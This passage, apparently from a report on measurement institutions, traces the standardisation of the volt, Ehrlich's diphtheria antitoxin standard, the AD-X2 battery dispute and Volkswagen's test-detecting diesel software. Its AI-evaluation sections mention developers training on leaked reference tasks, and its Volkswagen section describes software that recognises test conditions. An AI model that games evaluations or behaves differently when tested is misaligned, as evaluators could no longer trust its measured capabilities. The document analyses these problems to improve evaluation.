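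Laboratories maintained the volt with standard cells, batteries that hold a very steady voltage. An 1893 congress in Chicago set the value of one type, the Clark cell, at 1.434 volts. Later experiments showed that this was nearly 0.1% too high, so Germany used 1.4328. This was more accurate, but it meant that Germany's volt differed from the one used in the United States, Britain and France. *Announcement of a Change in the Value of the International Volt* (1910), published by NIST's predecessor, the Bureau of Standards, describes a German manufacturer that sold precision wattmeters to an American customer and forgot to allow for the difference. One instrument fell just outside the guaranteed accuracy and the customer rejected it, though it would have passed if both countries had used the same volt.

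By 1908 laboratories had switched to the steadier Weston cell, but they disagreed about its voltage. To find it, they passed a current through a known resistance and a silver solution and weighed the silver. The voltage follows from

E = mR/(zt)

where m is the mass of silver, R the resistance, t the time and z the agreed 1.118 milligrams of silver per unit of charge. An error in the silver goes straight into the volt. The results before the joint work, listed in the International Technical Committee's *Report to the International Committee on Electrical Units and Standards* (1912), depended on what separated the two electrodes:

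| Laboratory | Separator | Weston cell at 20°C (volts) |
|---|---|---|
| Reichsanstalt, Berlin | silk and porous cups | 1.01834 |
| Bureau of Standards, Washington | porous cups | 1.01837 |
| National Physical Laboratory, London | filter paper | 1.01843 |
| Bureau of Standards, Washington | filter paper | 1.01863 |
| Laboratoire Central d'Électricité, Paris | filter paper | 1.01879 |

The Americans proposed that the people who had made these measurements should work together in one laboratory. Delegates from Berlin, London and Paris joined the Americans in Washington from 4 April to 25 May 1910, bringing their own cells, resistances and chemicals. In the first silver experiment they connected ten devices in series, so that the same current ran through all of them and any difference in the amount of silver deposited had to come from the equipment or the method. Contamination and accidents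 spoiled that run, and they counted it as practice.

The delegates tested the standard cells by exchanging materials. Each prepared a key ingredient, mercurous sulphate, by his own laboratory's method, then built three cells from each of the four batches. By comparing the 48 cells, they could tell whether a discrepancy came from the chemical or from the person assembling the cell. All but a few abnormal cells agreed very well.

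The filter paper caused the main error by making the silver deposit too heavy. The delegates voted unanimously to discard results obtained with it, although most countries' official instructions required it and the French delegate had used it himself. They based the volt on the average of the four laboratories' cells and gave each laboratory equal weight, even though Washington had supplied 40 cells and Berlin only 15. They agreed on a value of 1.0183 volts, which the Bureau of Standards adopted on 1 January 1911.

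The German and French delegates refused to settle the full instructions for the silver method until each laboratory had done more experiments. The committee went ahead with the number anyway because it expected any remaining correction to be no more than a few parts in 100,000. Four American societies, two of them representing electricity companies, paid $500 each for the Europeans' travel. The companies needed everyone to use the same volt but had little reason to care which value the delegates chose.

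### The charge of serving Siemens

The engineers who objected in 1886 had reason to be suspicious. By the late 1880s Siemens's company dominated the low-voltage side of the German electrical industry. Helmholtz's daughter married into the Siemens family. Friedrich von Hefner-Alteneck, who designed the institute's standard lamp, had been one of Siemens's leading engineers and was among the first guests at the president's new house.

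The Reichsanstalt's measurements show little sign of favouritism. Edward Weston, an American instrument maker, invented both the Weston cell and manganin, the alloy that the Reichsanstalt used in its standard resistances. Hering found that the staff considered Weston's cell much better than the Clark cell, although they insisted on calling it the "cadmium cell", apparently to avoid admitting that it came from America. Bell's committee, which had no reason to please Siemens, also came to favour the Hefner lamp. Germany's choice of a more accurate volt in 1898 inconvenienced its own exporters. The Reichsanstalt's figure for the Weston cell was the closest of the five to the value agreed in Washington.

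Bias in the choice of work is harder to rule out. Subsidised testing for exporters was industrial policy, and comparing voltages cannot settle the engineers' complaint that the technical section would study the wrong questions. The engineers seem to have changed their minds, since Hagen and Scheel's article appeared in the association's own fiftieth-anniversary volume.

Siemens's potential gain from a false reading was limited because electrical companies bought instruments as well as selling them, foreign laboratories could repeat the measurements, and the state paid most of the Reichsanstalt's costs. But state funding did not protect the Reichsanstalt from government interference. Johannes Stark, who became its president in 1933, the year the Nazis took power, dissolved its governing board in 1935.

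## Diphtheria antitoxin and units defined by a reference sample

The Reichsanstalt tested thermometers and lamps against quantities that physicists could define. In 1895 Germany set up another state laboratory to test diphtheria antitoxin, a medicine whose active ingredient nobody could isolate or weigh. Paul Ehrlich, the physician who ran it from 1896, measured each batch by comparing it with a dried sample kept in a sealed tube. The World Health Organization (WHO) still uses reference samples to define units for many biological medicines.

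### A medicine nobody could weigh

In the early 1890s diphtheria killed about 60,000 children a year in Germany. Diphtheria bacteria release a toxin. An animal that survives rising doses of it develops a substance in its blood, called antitoxin, that makes the toxin harmless. In 1890 Emil Behring and Shibasaburo Kitasato showed that serum, the clear part of the blood, could carry this protection from one animal to another. Companies soon began injecting horses with the toxin and bottling the horses' serum. *Diphtheria serum and serotherapy* (Hüntelmann, 2007) reports that 23.6% of the 220 children in Berlin hospital trials in spring 1894 died, compared with more than half of patients before.

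Doctors could not tell how much antitoxin a bottle contained. The level in a horse's blood rose, peaked and fell, so the strength of its serum depended on the day it was bled. In 1895 the American physician Huddleston, in *Therapeutic Use of Antitoxin*, reported strengths of 300 to 2,000 units in samples from different horses. When the Berlin company Schering began to advertise serum in 1894, Ehrlich found it weaker than the label claimed. In 1896 *The Lancet*, a British medical journal, tested serum from nine suppliers in five countries and found large differences between brands and strengths far from those on the labels, as Liebenau (1990) recounts in *Paul Ehrlich as a Commercial Scientist and Research Administrator*.

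The suppliers did have a unit, which Behring had based on the toxin. He first found the smallest amount of toxin that would kill a 250-gram guinea pig. He then mixed ten times that amount with serum and looked for the smallest volume of serum that kept an animal alive. If a tenth of a millilitre was enough, one millilitre of the serum contained one unit. A unit was therefore enough antitoxin to neutralise 100 fatal doses.

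The size of a fatal dose varied because toxin lost strength in storage and guinea pigs differed in how much they could survive. *Variation in Susceptibility of Guinea-Pigs to Diphtheria Toxin* (Sudmersen and Glenny, 1910) found that it took more toxin to kill the animals in summer than in winter.

### Ehrlich's method

In a paper of 1897, Ehrlich compared twelve toxins with the same antitoxin. If Behring's definition had worked, one unit would have neutralised 100 fatal doses of each. These are the results for four of them:

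| Toxin | Smallest fatal dose (ml) | Fatal doses that one unit fully neutralised | Fatal doses that killed despite one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, weakened in storage | 0.009 | 33.4 | 39.4 |
| Fresh, with a preservative | 0.0165 | 54.4 | 76.3 |
| From several fresh cultures | 0.039 | 108 | 123 |
| Tested immediately | 0.0025 | 50 | 100 |

A laboratory would have counted this one unit as a third of a unit if it used the old toxin, and as slightly more than one unit if it used the toxin from several cultures.

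The old toxin's fatal dose had risen from 0.003 to 0.009 millilitres in storage, so it had lost two-thirds of its killing power. It took 39.4 of these larger doses, or about 0.35 millilitres, to kill an animal despite one unit of antitoxin. That volume of the old toxin would have contained about 118 fatal doses when it was fresh, which is within the range of the three fresh toxins. Ehrlich concluded that some of the toxin had turned into "toxoid", which no longer poisoned the animal but still used up antitoxin, so measuring only the killing power would not reveal it.

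Ehrlich therefore tied the unit to the antitoxin, which he could preserve. He found that water, oxygen, light and heat weakened serum, so he dried a batch and sealed it in airless tubes, using vacuum equipment lent by an electric lamp factory. Behring had made the serum for him at the chemical company Hoechst. According to *The Antibodies in Disease*, a medical article, Ehrlich's standard contained 1,700 units per gram.

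Testing a new batch took four steps:

1. The laboratory dissolves some of the dried standard so that a known volume contains exactly one unit. One gram in 1,700 millilitres of liquid, for example, gives one unit per millilitre.
2. It mixes one unit with increasing amounts of a test toxin and injects each mixture into a guinea pig of about 250 grams. The smallest amount of toxin that still kills the animal within a fixed time, such as five days, is called the L+ dose.
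3. It mixes the L+ dose with different volumes of the new serum and injects these mixtures into similar animals.
4. It finds the volume, v, at which the animals die just as they did with one unit of the standard. That volume contains one unit, so the potency is 1/v units per millilitre.

Suppose a company claims 400 units per millilitre. The laboratory dilutes the serum 400-fold and mixes one millilitre of the dilution with the L+ dose. If the guinea pig dies well before the deadline, the mixture contained less than one unit and the claim was too high. If a 350-fold dilution gives the same result as the standard, the serum contains 350 units per millilitre.

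Weakening of the toxin between tests does not matter much, because the laboratory measures the toxin against the standard each time. If guinea pigs are hardier in summer, this affects the tests of the standard and the new serum alike, so the effect largely cancels out. Individual animals still vary, so a laboratory needs several for a precise result. Ehrlich also recorded the L0 dose, the largest amount of toxin that left an animal unaffected. But two laboratories are more likely to agree on whether a guinea pig died by a deadline than on whether it was slightly ill.

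The method worked even though scientists disagreed about the chemistry. Once a unit of antitoxin was used up, one extra fatal dose should have killed the animal, but in Ehrlich's experiments it took 6 to 50. He explained this by proposing a second, weaker poison he called "toxon". The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had a rival theory of how toxin and antitoxin combine. Followers of either theory could compare a serum with the dried standard and get the same number.

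### Compulsory testing in Germany

In 1890 Robert Koch, Germany's most famous bacteriologist, announced a cure for tuberculosis that did not work. Several patients died after taking it, and the episode embarrassed German health officials, who had done nothing to test it. When Hoechst began selling diphtheria serum in August 1894, officials moved much faster. They considered making the serum in a state institute but dropped the idea, partly because Hoechst and Schering had already invested heavily and might sue for compensation. Instead, from 1 April 1895, companies could sell only serum that the state had certified.

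According to Hüntelmann, a medical official in each factory, paid by the company but answerable to the state, watched the horses being bled. The official then locked up the vessel of serum and sent a sample to the state laboratory. If the laboratory confirmed the purity and the company's figure for potency, it issued a certificate and the official released the serum for bottling. Each bottle carried a number that could be traced to the horse and the day of bleeding. A serum maker could not legally sell a batch without submitting a sample, whereas thermometer makers could keep their worst products away from the Reichsanstalt.

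Once the laboratory found that a serum was weak, removing it from pharmacies could still be slow. The laboratory notified a Prussian ministry, which notified the imperial interior office, which asked the Imperial Health Office to draft a decree. Each German state then had to issue its own version before local officials could collect the bottles.

The system also made the laboratory financially dependent on the companies whose serum it tested. Each company paid 1,000 marks to enter and then a fee for each batch, starting at 50 marks for up to five litres. In *Two Cultures of Regulation?*, a comparison of Germany and France, Hüntelmann reports that these fees were the laboratory's main income. The Reichsanstalt depended far less on fees. Hoechst sold nearly three-quarters of Germany's diphtheria serum, so it was probably the largest payer, but it could not take its business elsewhere because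 the law required the test.

Ehrlich's own ties to Hoechst are more troubling. In March 1894, two years before he became director, he agreed to work exclusively with the company for 15 years. He developed the official procedures in cooperation with Hoechst and Schering, and he wrote that some other companies had repeatedly produced inconsistent results. Companies also had to collect fresh test toxin from his laboratory about every three weeks, which Liebenau thinks favoured the established firms. When the laboratory moved to Frankfurt in 1899, close to Hoechst's factory, critics feared that it would become the company's institute. *The Lancet* had rated Hoechst's and Schering's serum the best of those it tested, so Ehrlich may have had good reason to prefer those companies, but that result cannot show whether he treated their rivals fairly.

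France kept production and testing even closer together. The Pasteur Institute made most of the country's serum and checked the serum's quality itself, and its members dominated the commission that authorised producers.

Foreign governments, unlike German companies, had a choice about the tests, so their decisions are better evidence of respect for Ehrlich's measurements. The United States adopted a unit based on Ehrlich's serum. *Immunity unit for standardizing diphtheria antitoxin, based on Ehrlich's normal serum* (Rosenau, 1905), from the US government's laboratory, sets out this unit.

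### The St. Louis deaths

Before 1901 the United States had no national controls on antitoxin. The St. Louis health department made its own, partly from the blood of a retired milk-wagon horse named Jim, who produced more than 30 quarts (about 28 litres) of it, according to an FDA history. In the autumn of 1901, a five-year-old girl who had received the antitoxin died of tetanus, and investigators traced the serum to Jim. The department had killed him after he caught tetanus, but two officials had let some of his contaminated serum go out, and thirteen children died.

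Ehrlich's test would not have prevented this, because serum with plenty of diphtheria antitoxin can also contain tetanus toxin. Potency and purity are separate properties, and a laboratory has to test for both. Having a public body as the manufacturer did not prevent this either.

Doctors worried that parents would now refuse the treatment. In December 1901 a speaker at the *New York Medical Jurisprudence Society* (1902) warned that distrust could cause far more deaths than the bad serum had, unless doctors demanded guaranteed purity. Nine children in New Jersey had also died after receiving contaminated smallpox vaccine.

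Congress passed the Biologics Control Act on 1 July 1902. *Biologics Oversight Challenges Federal Regulators* (Wechsler, 2006) explains that the Act gave the government's Hygienic Laboratory the power to license and inspect manufacturers of antitoxins, vaccines and similar products. This also solved the problem of getting samples, because a company had to cooperate with the laboratory to keep its licence, whether or not it respected the laboratory's science. In both Germany and the United States, a medical scandal had persuaded politicians to grant this power. Ehrlich's method gave the American laboratory a way to measure potency, but the laboratory gained access to the factories only because children had died.

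### From insulin to International Units

Insulin raised the same difficulty in 1922. Early extracts were so impure that their weight was a poor guide to their strength. Researchers in Toronto proposed a unit based on the amount that lowered the blood sugar of a healthy two-kilogram rabbit by 45%, according to *On the occasion of the centennial of insulin therapy (1922–2022)*. Another early definition used the amount that gave such a rabbit convulsions. Both had the same weakness as Behring's unit, because rabbits vary just as guinea pigs do.

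The British pharmacologist Henry Dale extended Ehrlich's method of measuring against a standard sample to insulin and other products. In the 1920s the League of Nations began supplying international samples through a commission on biological standards. WHO took over this work in the late 1940s, and its expert committee still meets every year (*International Biological Reference Preparations for Epidemic Infectious Diseases* gives the history). The International Unit of diphtheria antitoxin is the neutralising power of a stated amount of the international standard, a dried horse serum.

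Insulin no longer needs a biological definition because chemists learned to purify it well enough to weigh it. One unit of human insulin is now 0.0347 milligrams, according to *Development of insulin and its pharmacology and perioperative use*. Horse antitoxin is a mixture, so its strength still has to be measured against a reference sample.

Laboratories use up the international samples, so each one has to be replaced. NIBSC, Britain's biological standards laboratory, prepares and calibrates many of these samples. Scientists produce a new batch while some of the old one remains, and several laboratories measure the two side by side. This gives the new batch a value in the existing unit.

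WHO (2015) describes a study of this kind for diphtheria toxoid, the harmless form of the toxin used in vaccines. Each sealed glass ampoule of the existing standard contained 1,100 units. Twenty-five laboratories in 15 countries used that standard to measure a new preparation and found 1,874 units per ampoule. The new ampoules contain more toxoid, but the size of the unit stayed the same. The laboratories mixed toxoid with antitoxin and watched for clumps to form, so they did not need guinea pigs.

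Small errors in each replacement could add up over several generations. Once the early samples have run out, nobody can check later ones against them, and comparing only recent samples might miss a change they all share, as happened with the copies of the kilogram.

Industry often supplies the samples. Pharmaceutical companies have typically provided the international standards for fertility hormones, according to *The influence of the pharmaceutical industry on the development of gonadotrophins*. A company gains little from exaggerating the strength of a sample that other laboratories will measure. But it could still benefit if its own product behaves more like the sample in the test than its competitors' products do.

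### What the unit leaves out

A reference sample lets doctors compare the strength of antitoxin made in different countries. The comparison does not show what antitoxin is, how it works, or whether a given number of units will cure a child. In Ehrlich's test, the toxin and antitoxin were mixed before being injected into an animal, whereas a sick child already has toxin in the body. Evidence that the serum saved lives had to come from hospitals, and German officials collected statistics on patients for a year after compulsory testing began.

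The reference sample must also resemble the material being measured. NIBSC offers one diphtheria antitoxin mainly for calibrating other standards, but tells laboratories to use a different one when they measure antitoxin in human blood.

### A reference model for AI

AI evaluators could borrow this approach by agreeing on a reference model, which they would keep unchanged and test alongside each new model. If two institutes gave it the same tasks and got different scores, they would know that their methods differed, perhaps because one had allowed more attempts or better tools. They would need to freeze the model's weights, software and settings. They would also need their own secure copies, because a company can change a model that it runs on its own computers. The model would have to pass some of the tasks and fail others. As AI improved, the institutes would have to replace it often, and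 test the old and new reference models together each time.

Even then, they would learn less from the comparison than Ehrlich did from his. Half the volume of a serum contains half the antitoxin, so he could say one serum was twice as strong as another. AI models have no equivalent of dilution, and calling one model twice as capable as another makes sense only if AI ability is a measurable quantity.

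Institutes could also share a reference set of tasks, but they would have to keep it secret. Ehrlich could give his standard serum to manufacturers without spoiling the test, because owning some did not make a weak batch any stronger. But AI developers who obtained the tasks could train a model on the answers, which is why evaluators use held-out data. Publishing the reference model would cause a similar problem, since developers could find the tasks where it does badly and train their own models to beat it there. Even a secret set may leak when an institute tests a model on the developer's computers, because the developer may be able to record the questions. Unlike a laboratory, which can count its remaining ampoules, an institute might not notice that its tasks had leaked until models did much worse on a fresh set.

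## The battery additive dispute at the US National Bureau of Standards

The law required German serum makers to accept Ehrlich's tests. The US National Bureau of Standards, NIST's predecessor, could not force manufacturers to accept its tests, although other government agencies often acted on its findings. In 1953 a new Secretary of Commerce forced its director, Allen Astin, to resign after the Bureau's scientists concluded that a popular powder for car batteries did nothing. Astin kept his job in the end, but the powder stayed on the market.

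### The powder and its maker

As a lead-acid battery runs down, fine crystals of lead sulfate form on its plates, and charging turns them back into lead and lead dioxide. If the battery is left discharged for a long time, the crystals grow larger and harder, and the battery becomes difficult to charge. Slow charging, interrupted by discharging, can revive such a "sulfated" battery without any additive.

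Jess Ritchie, a former bulldozer operator in Oakland, California, sold a powder called AD-X2 that he said worked better than other battery additives. He had a sixth-grade education and had studied engineering by correspondence. His consultant, Merle Randall, was a retired Berkeley chemist who had co-written a standard textbook. In their brochure, they claimed that the powder restored about 70% of discarded sulfated batteries. NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of Elio Passaglia's history of the Bureau, reports that Bureau chemists found only magnesium and sodium sulfates (Epsom salt and Glauber's salt) in the powder, with traces of other elements.

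The Bureau had tested battery additives since 1919 without finding one that helped. In 1931 it published a leaflet that condemned them as a class but named no brands, because its policy was not to endorse or condemn any company's product. This was unfair to Ritchie. A battery salesman showed the leaflet to one of his contacts, but when Ritchie's side asked for a test of AD-X2, the Bureau replied that it did not test products for private companies and already knew what these salts did.

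George Vinal, the Bureau's head of battery research, included the battery additive AD-X2 in a small test in January 1949. Five months later he was still writing to the National Better Business Bureau, a business-funded group that checked advertising, as though he had not tested it. He had also asked the group whether he should update the leaflet. In 1950 the Bureau let the group name AD-X2 as ineffective in a bulletin, and the group distributed 50,000 copies. According to NIST's history, the Bureau followed its policy throughout, but the same chapter describes letting the group name AD-X2 as a departure from a long-standing rule.

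Sales rose at first, because magazines sympathised with the small manufacturer. After the Bureau published fuller results in January 1951 as Circular 504, sales fell from $75,000 in the first quarter of that year to $40,000 in the last.

### Testing on Ritchie's terms

A customer who added AD-X2 to a flat battery and charged it slowly might well see it recover, but could not tell whether the powder had helped. The Bureau therefore put untreated cells through the same process, and they did just as well as the treated ones.

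Ritchie's supporters objected to the procedure, so the Bureau repeated the work with a test that Randall had designed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against false advertising, asked for new tests because the Bureau's first ones had used packets from Oakland's Better Business Bureau, and the FTC could not link the results to samples it had supplied itself. Between March 1952 and May 1953 the Bureau tested AD-X2 on 126 batteries.

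Meanwhile, Ritchie's distributors had persuaded 28 senators and a congressman to write to the Bureau. Astin hoped to end the matter with a test that followed Ritchie's own procedure, and APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2024) notes that he supervised it personally. The test took place in June 1952:

1. Ritchie inspected and approved the batteries.
2. The staff numbered them and treated half, chosen at random. Only Astin knew which half, so the people taking the measurements could not favour either group.
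3. The staff charged and discharged the batteries while Ritchie's representative watched.
4. A panel that included Ritchie examined plates from five treated and five untreated batteries.

The panel could not tell the treated batteries from the untreated ones, and a statistical analysis of the measurements found no benefit. The test could have shown a difference, because a panel that was only guessing would have had a 1 in 252 chance of picking out all five treated batteries from the ten.

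Ritchie rejected the result because he disagreed with Astin about when to add water to the batteries. His procedure called for replacing some of the acid with water whenever the liquid's specific gravity (its density relative to water) rose above 1.280. AD-X2 raises the density slightly, so the treated batteries might have received water when the untreated ones did not. Astin believed they had agreed on a limit of 1.325, and on adding water to all the batteries on a charging line if enough cells crossed it, but nobody had put this in writing. Ritchie called the change a "ruinous deviation" and listed nine others. According to the National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), he had never asked to stop the test on those grounds. Astin was right about the science, since the original rule could have led to the two groups being treated differently, but a signed protocol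 would have made Ritchie's objection much harder to defend.

A maker can always argue that a negative result would have been positive under other conditions. AI evaluators have the same problem with elicitation.

### The tests at MIT

Blake O'Connor, a staff member of the Senate Select Committee on Small Business, took up Ritchie's cause and asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for independent tests. The Bureau declined to take part because it thought Ritchie's supporters would accept an unfavorable result more readily from MIT alone. In December 1952 Harold Weber, an MIT chemical engineer, reported eight differences between treated and untreated cells.

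The committee's press release included an analysis by Keith Laidler, a chemist who had been Ritchie's consultant. He wrote that the tests showed "beyond reasonable doubt that this material is in fact valuable". MIT had not drawn that conclusion. The release left out a comment by Weber's colleague James Beattie, who could not say that the effects would help a battery in normal use.

When the Bureau checked the eight findings, it could confirm only that treated cells gave off smaller bubbles while charging. MIT had used very dilute acid, which occurs only in flat or nearly flat batteries. Physics Today's *The Astin Case* adds that most of MIT's tests drew currents of 5 to 10 amperes, whereas starting a car takes 200 to 300. The Bureau also found that ordinary mixtures of the two salts behaved like AD-X2, which counted against Laidler's suggestion that an impurity made the additive special.

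Much of the disagreement was about what to measure. MIT had looked for any effect of the powder on a cell, while the Bureau wanted to know whether the powder improved a battery in normal use. This difference does not explain the whole disagreement, because the Bureau could not reproduce some of MIT's results even with dilute acid.

Weber later told the senators that limited laboratory experiments could not settle whether AD-X2 was commercially useful. His caution applied to the Bureau's experiments too, but the Bureau could also cite an Army field trial on 200 batteries, with untreated ones for comparison, that found no benefit. Two of the six main military sites that tested AD-X2 reported good results, though the military criticised one of them for not checking whether slow charging alone would have worked.

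### The Secretary's case

The Post Office used the Bureau's tests to accuse Ritchie of mail fraud. It offered to drop the case if he gave up mail-order sales, which made up less than 1% of his business, but he refused. Astin and seven colleagues testified at the hearing in October 1952, which Ritchie did not attend. On 24 February 1953 the Post Office began marking his mail "Fraudulent" and returning it to its senders. Three days later it suspended the order at the request of Sinclair Weeks, President Eisenhower's new Secretary of Commerce and Astin's superior.

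Weeks explained himself to the Senate committee on 31 March. He had found no complaints from users and many testimonials from companies that ran trucks and buses. A commercial laboratory that Ritchie had hired reported good results from 362 days of field tests. The Bureau had also discussed its publications in advance with people who might want AD-X2 off the market. As a "practical man", Weeks thought the Bureau had ignored "the play of the market place" and that customers should be able to judge the product.

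He also worried about the Bureau's power. The Post Office treated it as a "Supreme Court" on technical questions, and a small company could rarely afford experts to challenge it. The comparison was a fair description of technical authority, since the Bureau could not give Ritchie orders but its reports led other agencies to act against him. Astin did not really answer when a senator asked whether that made the Bureau a regulator in practice. He replied that it was "a fact finding organization".

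Weeks's trust in the market was harder to defend, because although sales showed that customers were satisfied, few of them had an untreated battery for comparison. The instructions on the packet, such as cleaning the terminals and charging slowly, were good advice with or without the powder. Weeks's own evidence had the same problem. A company of which he was a director had bought a new battery for $1,300, then found that the old one worked again after treatment with AD-X2. Astin told the senators that a fleet owner could learn something by treating half of the fleet's batteries and using them all in the same way.

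### Removal and protest

Weeks had asked an assistant secretary, the former pen manufacturer Craig Sheaffer, to investigate. On 4 March Sheaffer stopped the Bureau from giving the public information about battery additives, and on 24 March he asked Astin to resign. No previous director had been asked to resign. The Bureau had lost its director and its freedom to publish on the subject, as the US AI centre would in 2026.

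The news broke on 31 March, the day Weeks testified, in a column that ran in about 300 newspapers. Critical editorials followed across the country. The American Institute of Physics warned Weeks that an apparently political dismissal would make it harder to recruit scientists to government. Someone left two dozen carnations at the Bureau's gates with a card "in memory of" Astin and the Bureau's traditions, according to History Today's *AD-X2*.

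As many as 400 employees threatened to resign. Many of the Bureau's staff developed weapons and could easily find better-paid jobs in industry. The head of weapons development warned that losing staff in one area could set back the country's guided missile programme.

Weeks had also promised an outside review of the Bureau, which needed scientists' cooperation. Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, refused to organise a study of the battery tests unless Astin stayed on temporarily. Weeks agreed on 17 April, a day before Astin's resignation was due to take effect. In August he reinstated Astin permanently, on the unanimous advice of the Visiting Committee, a group of outside scientists that the law required the Bureau to have. According to Martin (2025), a historian of science at Durham University, the committee's members had doubted whether Astin was the right director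 until his dismissal made him a symbol.

### Two kinds of verdict

The Academy's committee, led by the retired General Electric executive Zay Jeffries, published its findings in November 1953. Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* reports that the committee rated the Bureau's tests "excellent", found enough evidence to support the view that AD-X2 was "without merit", and advised against further tests. Weeks welcomed the report. Ritchie called it a "whitewash" that the Bureau had mostly written.

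His complaint had some basis, because the committee relied heavily on the Bureau's data and briefings. But the committee included leading statisticians, and it issued two volumes of test data with its 34-page report, so other scientists could check its reasoning. MIT had also shown that an outside laboratory could run its own experiments.

The Jeffries committee also requested a trial in the Bureau's power supply, where staff treated three cells and left three untreated. After ten and a half years, the treated cells averaged 3.5% of the capacity of the untreated ones. Three cells per group are too few to prove that AD-X2 did harm, but the result did not support Ritchie's claim that field use would reveal a benefit.

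Politicians and lawyers were less impressed by the Bureau's evidence. The Senate committee held five days of hearings in June 1953, and most witnesses favoured AD-X2. Its chairman, Edward Thye, insisted that people who kept buying the powder "can't be all fools". Martin argues that each step in the Bureau's reasoning made its case more convincing to scientists but gave sceptical senators something else to question. They could object that laboratory conditions differed from those on the road, that the tests were shorter than a battery's life, and that the statistics were obscure.

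In August 1953 the Post Office cancelled its fraud order because it could not prove that Ritchie had meant to deceive anyone. The FTC brought its own complaint in 1954 and heard evidence over 103 sessions, including testimony from users in 13 cities. Its examiner decided that the users' testimony offset the scientific evidence, and the full commission dismissed the complaint in 1956. Ritchie then advertised AD-X2 as government tested and approved, until the FTC ordered him to stop in 1960. He also sued the government for $2.4 million, but in 1961, after seeing the government's evidence, he asked the court to dismiss the case.

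### What the affair cost and what changed

A second committee, led by Mervin Kelly, president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, examined the whole Bureau. Physics Today's *The Kelly Committee* prints long extracts from the committee's October 1953 report. Other agencies, mainly the military, were paying for about five-sixths of the Bureau's work. The basic programmes, which included measurement standards, had shrunk from 1,330 staff-years in 1950 to 1,032 in 1952. The committee recommended restoring them to the 1950 level within two years.

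It also advised moving the main weapons projects to the Department of Defense, and about 2,000 people left the Bureau in September 1953. The battery affair was only part of the reason, because the Visiting Committee had already recommended the move in 1952. The transfer made the Bureau less dependent on one powerful customer, but took away the employees whose threats to leave had most worried the government.

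For tests of commercial products, the committee gave the Secretary responsibility for non-technical policy, such as dealings with other agencies, and left the technical content to the director. This kept the science out of the Secretary's control, but a hostile Secretary could still use the rules to limit which products the Bureau tested. The committee rejected proposals to put an administrator above the scientific director or to move the Bureau out of the Commerce Department. It also recommended advisory groups appointed by eight scientific and technical societies, which gave outside experts a regular role in reviewing the Bureau's work.

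The Bureau later stopped testing commercial products, which spared it similar disputes but ended a service to other agencies. The ban on distributing Circular 504 was apparently never lifted, even after the Academy supported the Bureau's conclusions. The Bureau's full report on its AD-X2 tests is dated April 1953 and carries a stamp approving it for public release in October 2015.

### Strength or good fortune?

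Some of what saved the Bureau was in place before the crisis. It had run controlled tests and kept detailed records. The Visiting Committee had a legal right to advise the Secretary of Commerce, and many employees had skills that other employers wanted. When the Commerce Department told staff to burn their copies of Circular 504, they got the department to impound the copies instead, and a colleague photographed the underlying data.

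The Bureau was also lucky in its opponents and its director. Weeks had promised a review that he needed the Academy's help to hold, and he was willing to change his mind. MIT's scientists refused to endorse the claims that others made from their data. Astin was mild and stayed out of party politics, unlike his predecessor, Edward Condon, an outspoken liberal who had left in 1951 after years of political attacks. The product was a cheap and mostly harmless powder, so the government gave up little by backing down.

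Martin concludes that the scientists won a political victory rather than an argument about the facts, and the dates support him. Weeks reinstated Astin in August, more than two months before the Academy's committee reported on the battery tests. The quality of the Bureau's work gave its defenders a good cause, but Astin kept his job because opposition from scientists, newspapers and his own staff had made removing him too politically damaging.

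## Volkswagen's diesel cars and the laboratory test they recognised

Jess Ritchie could dispute the battery tests partly because nobody had written down when to add water. The official tests for car exhausts had no such gap, because the rules fixed the car's speed at every second, the laboratory temperature and the way to calculate the result. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed these tests in the United States, but in ordinary driving they emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that harm health and contribute to smog. Daly and Krisher (2015) reported for the Associated Press that the company's software fooled the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which certifies new cars, for seven years.

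### A drive on rollers

For an official test, a driver runs the car on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The driver follows a prescribed sequence of speeds, called a driving cycle, while instruments analyse the exhaust. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes the main American cycle, which lasts 1,877 seconds, covers 17.8 kilometres and never exceeds 91 km/h. The laboratory is kept between 20 and 30°C. The cycle begins with a cold engine and, after a ten-minute pause, repeats the opening phase with the engine warm.

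Fixing the test conditions makes cars easier to compare, because their NOx emissions depend on speed, acceleration, hills and temperature. The American cycle was also originally realistic, because its designers based it on a drive through Los Angeles.

But Volkswagen's engineers also knew from the same details exactly what a test looked like. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's list of what the software monitored: the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. These inputs, the agency wrote, "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". A car on rollers, for example, can cover several kilometres without anyone turning the steering wheel. The software turned the emission controls fully on when the readings matched a test and made them less effective at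 other times. American law bans such software as a "defeat device".

Volkswagen stood to gain from weakening emission controls outside the test, because the controls use up fuel or chemicals. One type, a lean NOx trap, stores nitrogen oxides, and the engine must regularly burn extra fuel to clear it. Another injects a urea solution into the exhaust from a tank that the owner has to refill.

Repeating the official test would not have exposed the software, because it would have recognised the test each time. Ten laboratories could have agreed on the same wrong result, just as national laboratories agreed in 2014 on a kilogram that was off by 35 µg. The United States had added test cycles for hard acceleration and for driving with air conditioning, but those were also set in advance.

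Carmakers could also exploit a fixed test without a defeat device. *The EU’s response to the “dieselgate” scandal* (European Court of Auditors, 2019) lists ways some did so under the old European test cycle, including adjusting the brakes, choosing favourable tyres and disconnecting the alternator. Between 2001 and 2016, average carbon dioxide emissions from new European cars fell by 52 grams per kilometre in official tests, but by only about 17 grams on the road. About two-thirds of the apparent improvement existed only in the laboratory. The road figures are estimates from drivers' fuel records, but the gap is too large for careless record-keeping to explain.

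### Three cars in California

In 2011 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported that diesel cars in Europe emitted, on average, four to seven times the NOx limit on its test routes. The finding prompted the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, to commission West Virginia University to road-test diesels sold in the United States. The university's team had proposed a budget of about $194,000, with several options, and received about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). Representatives of Horiba, which made the portable instrument the team used, made the first approach. Horiba could expect to sell more instruments if road testing spread, so it mattered that the team checked the instrument against a government laboratory.

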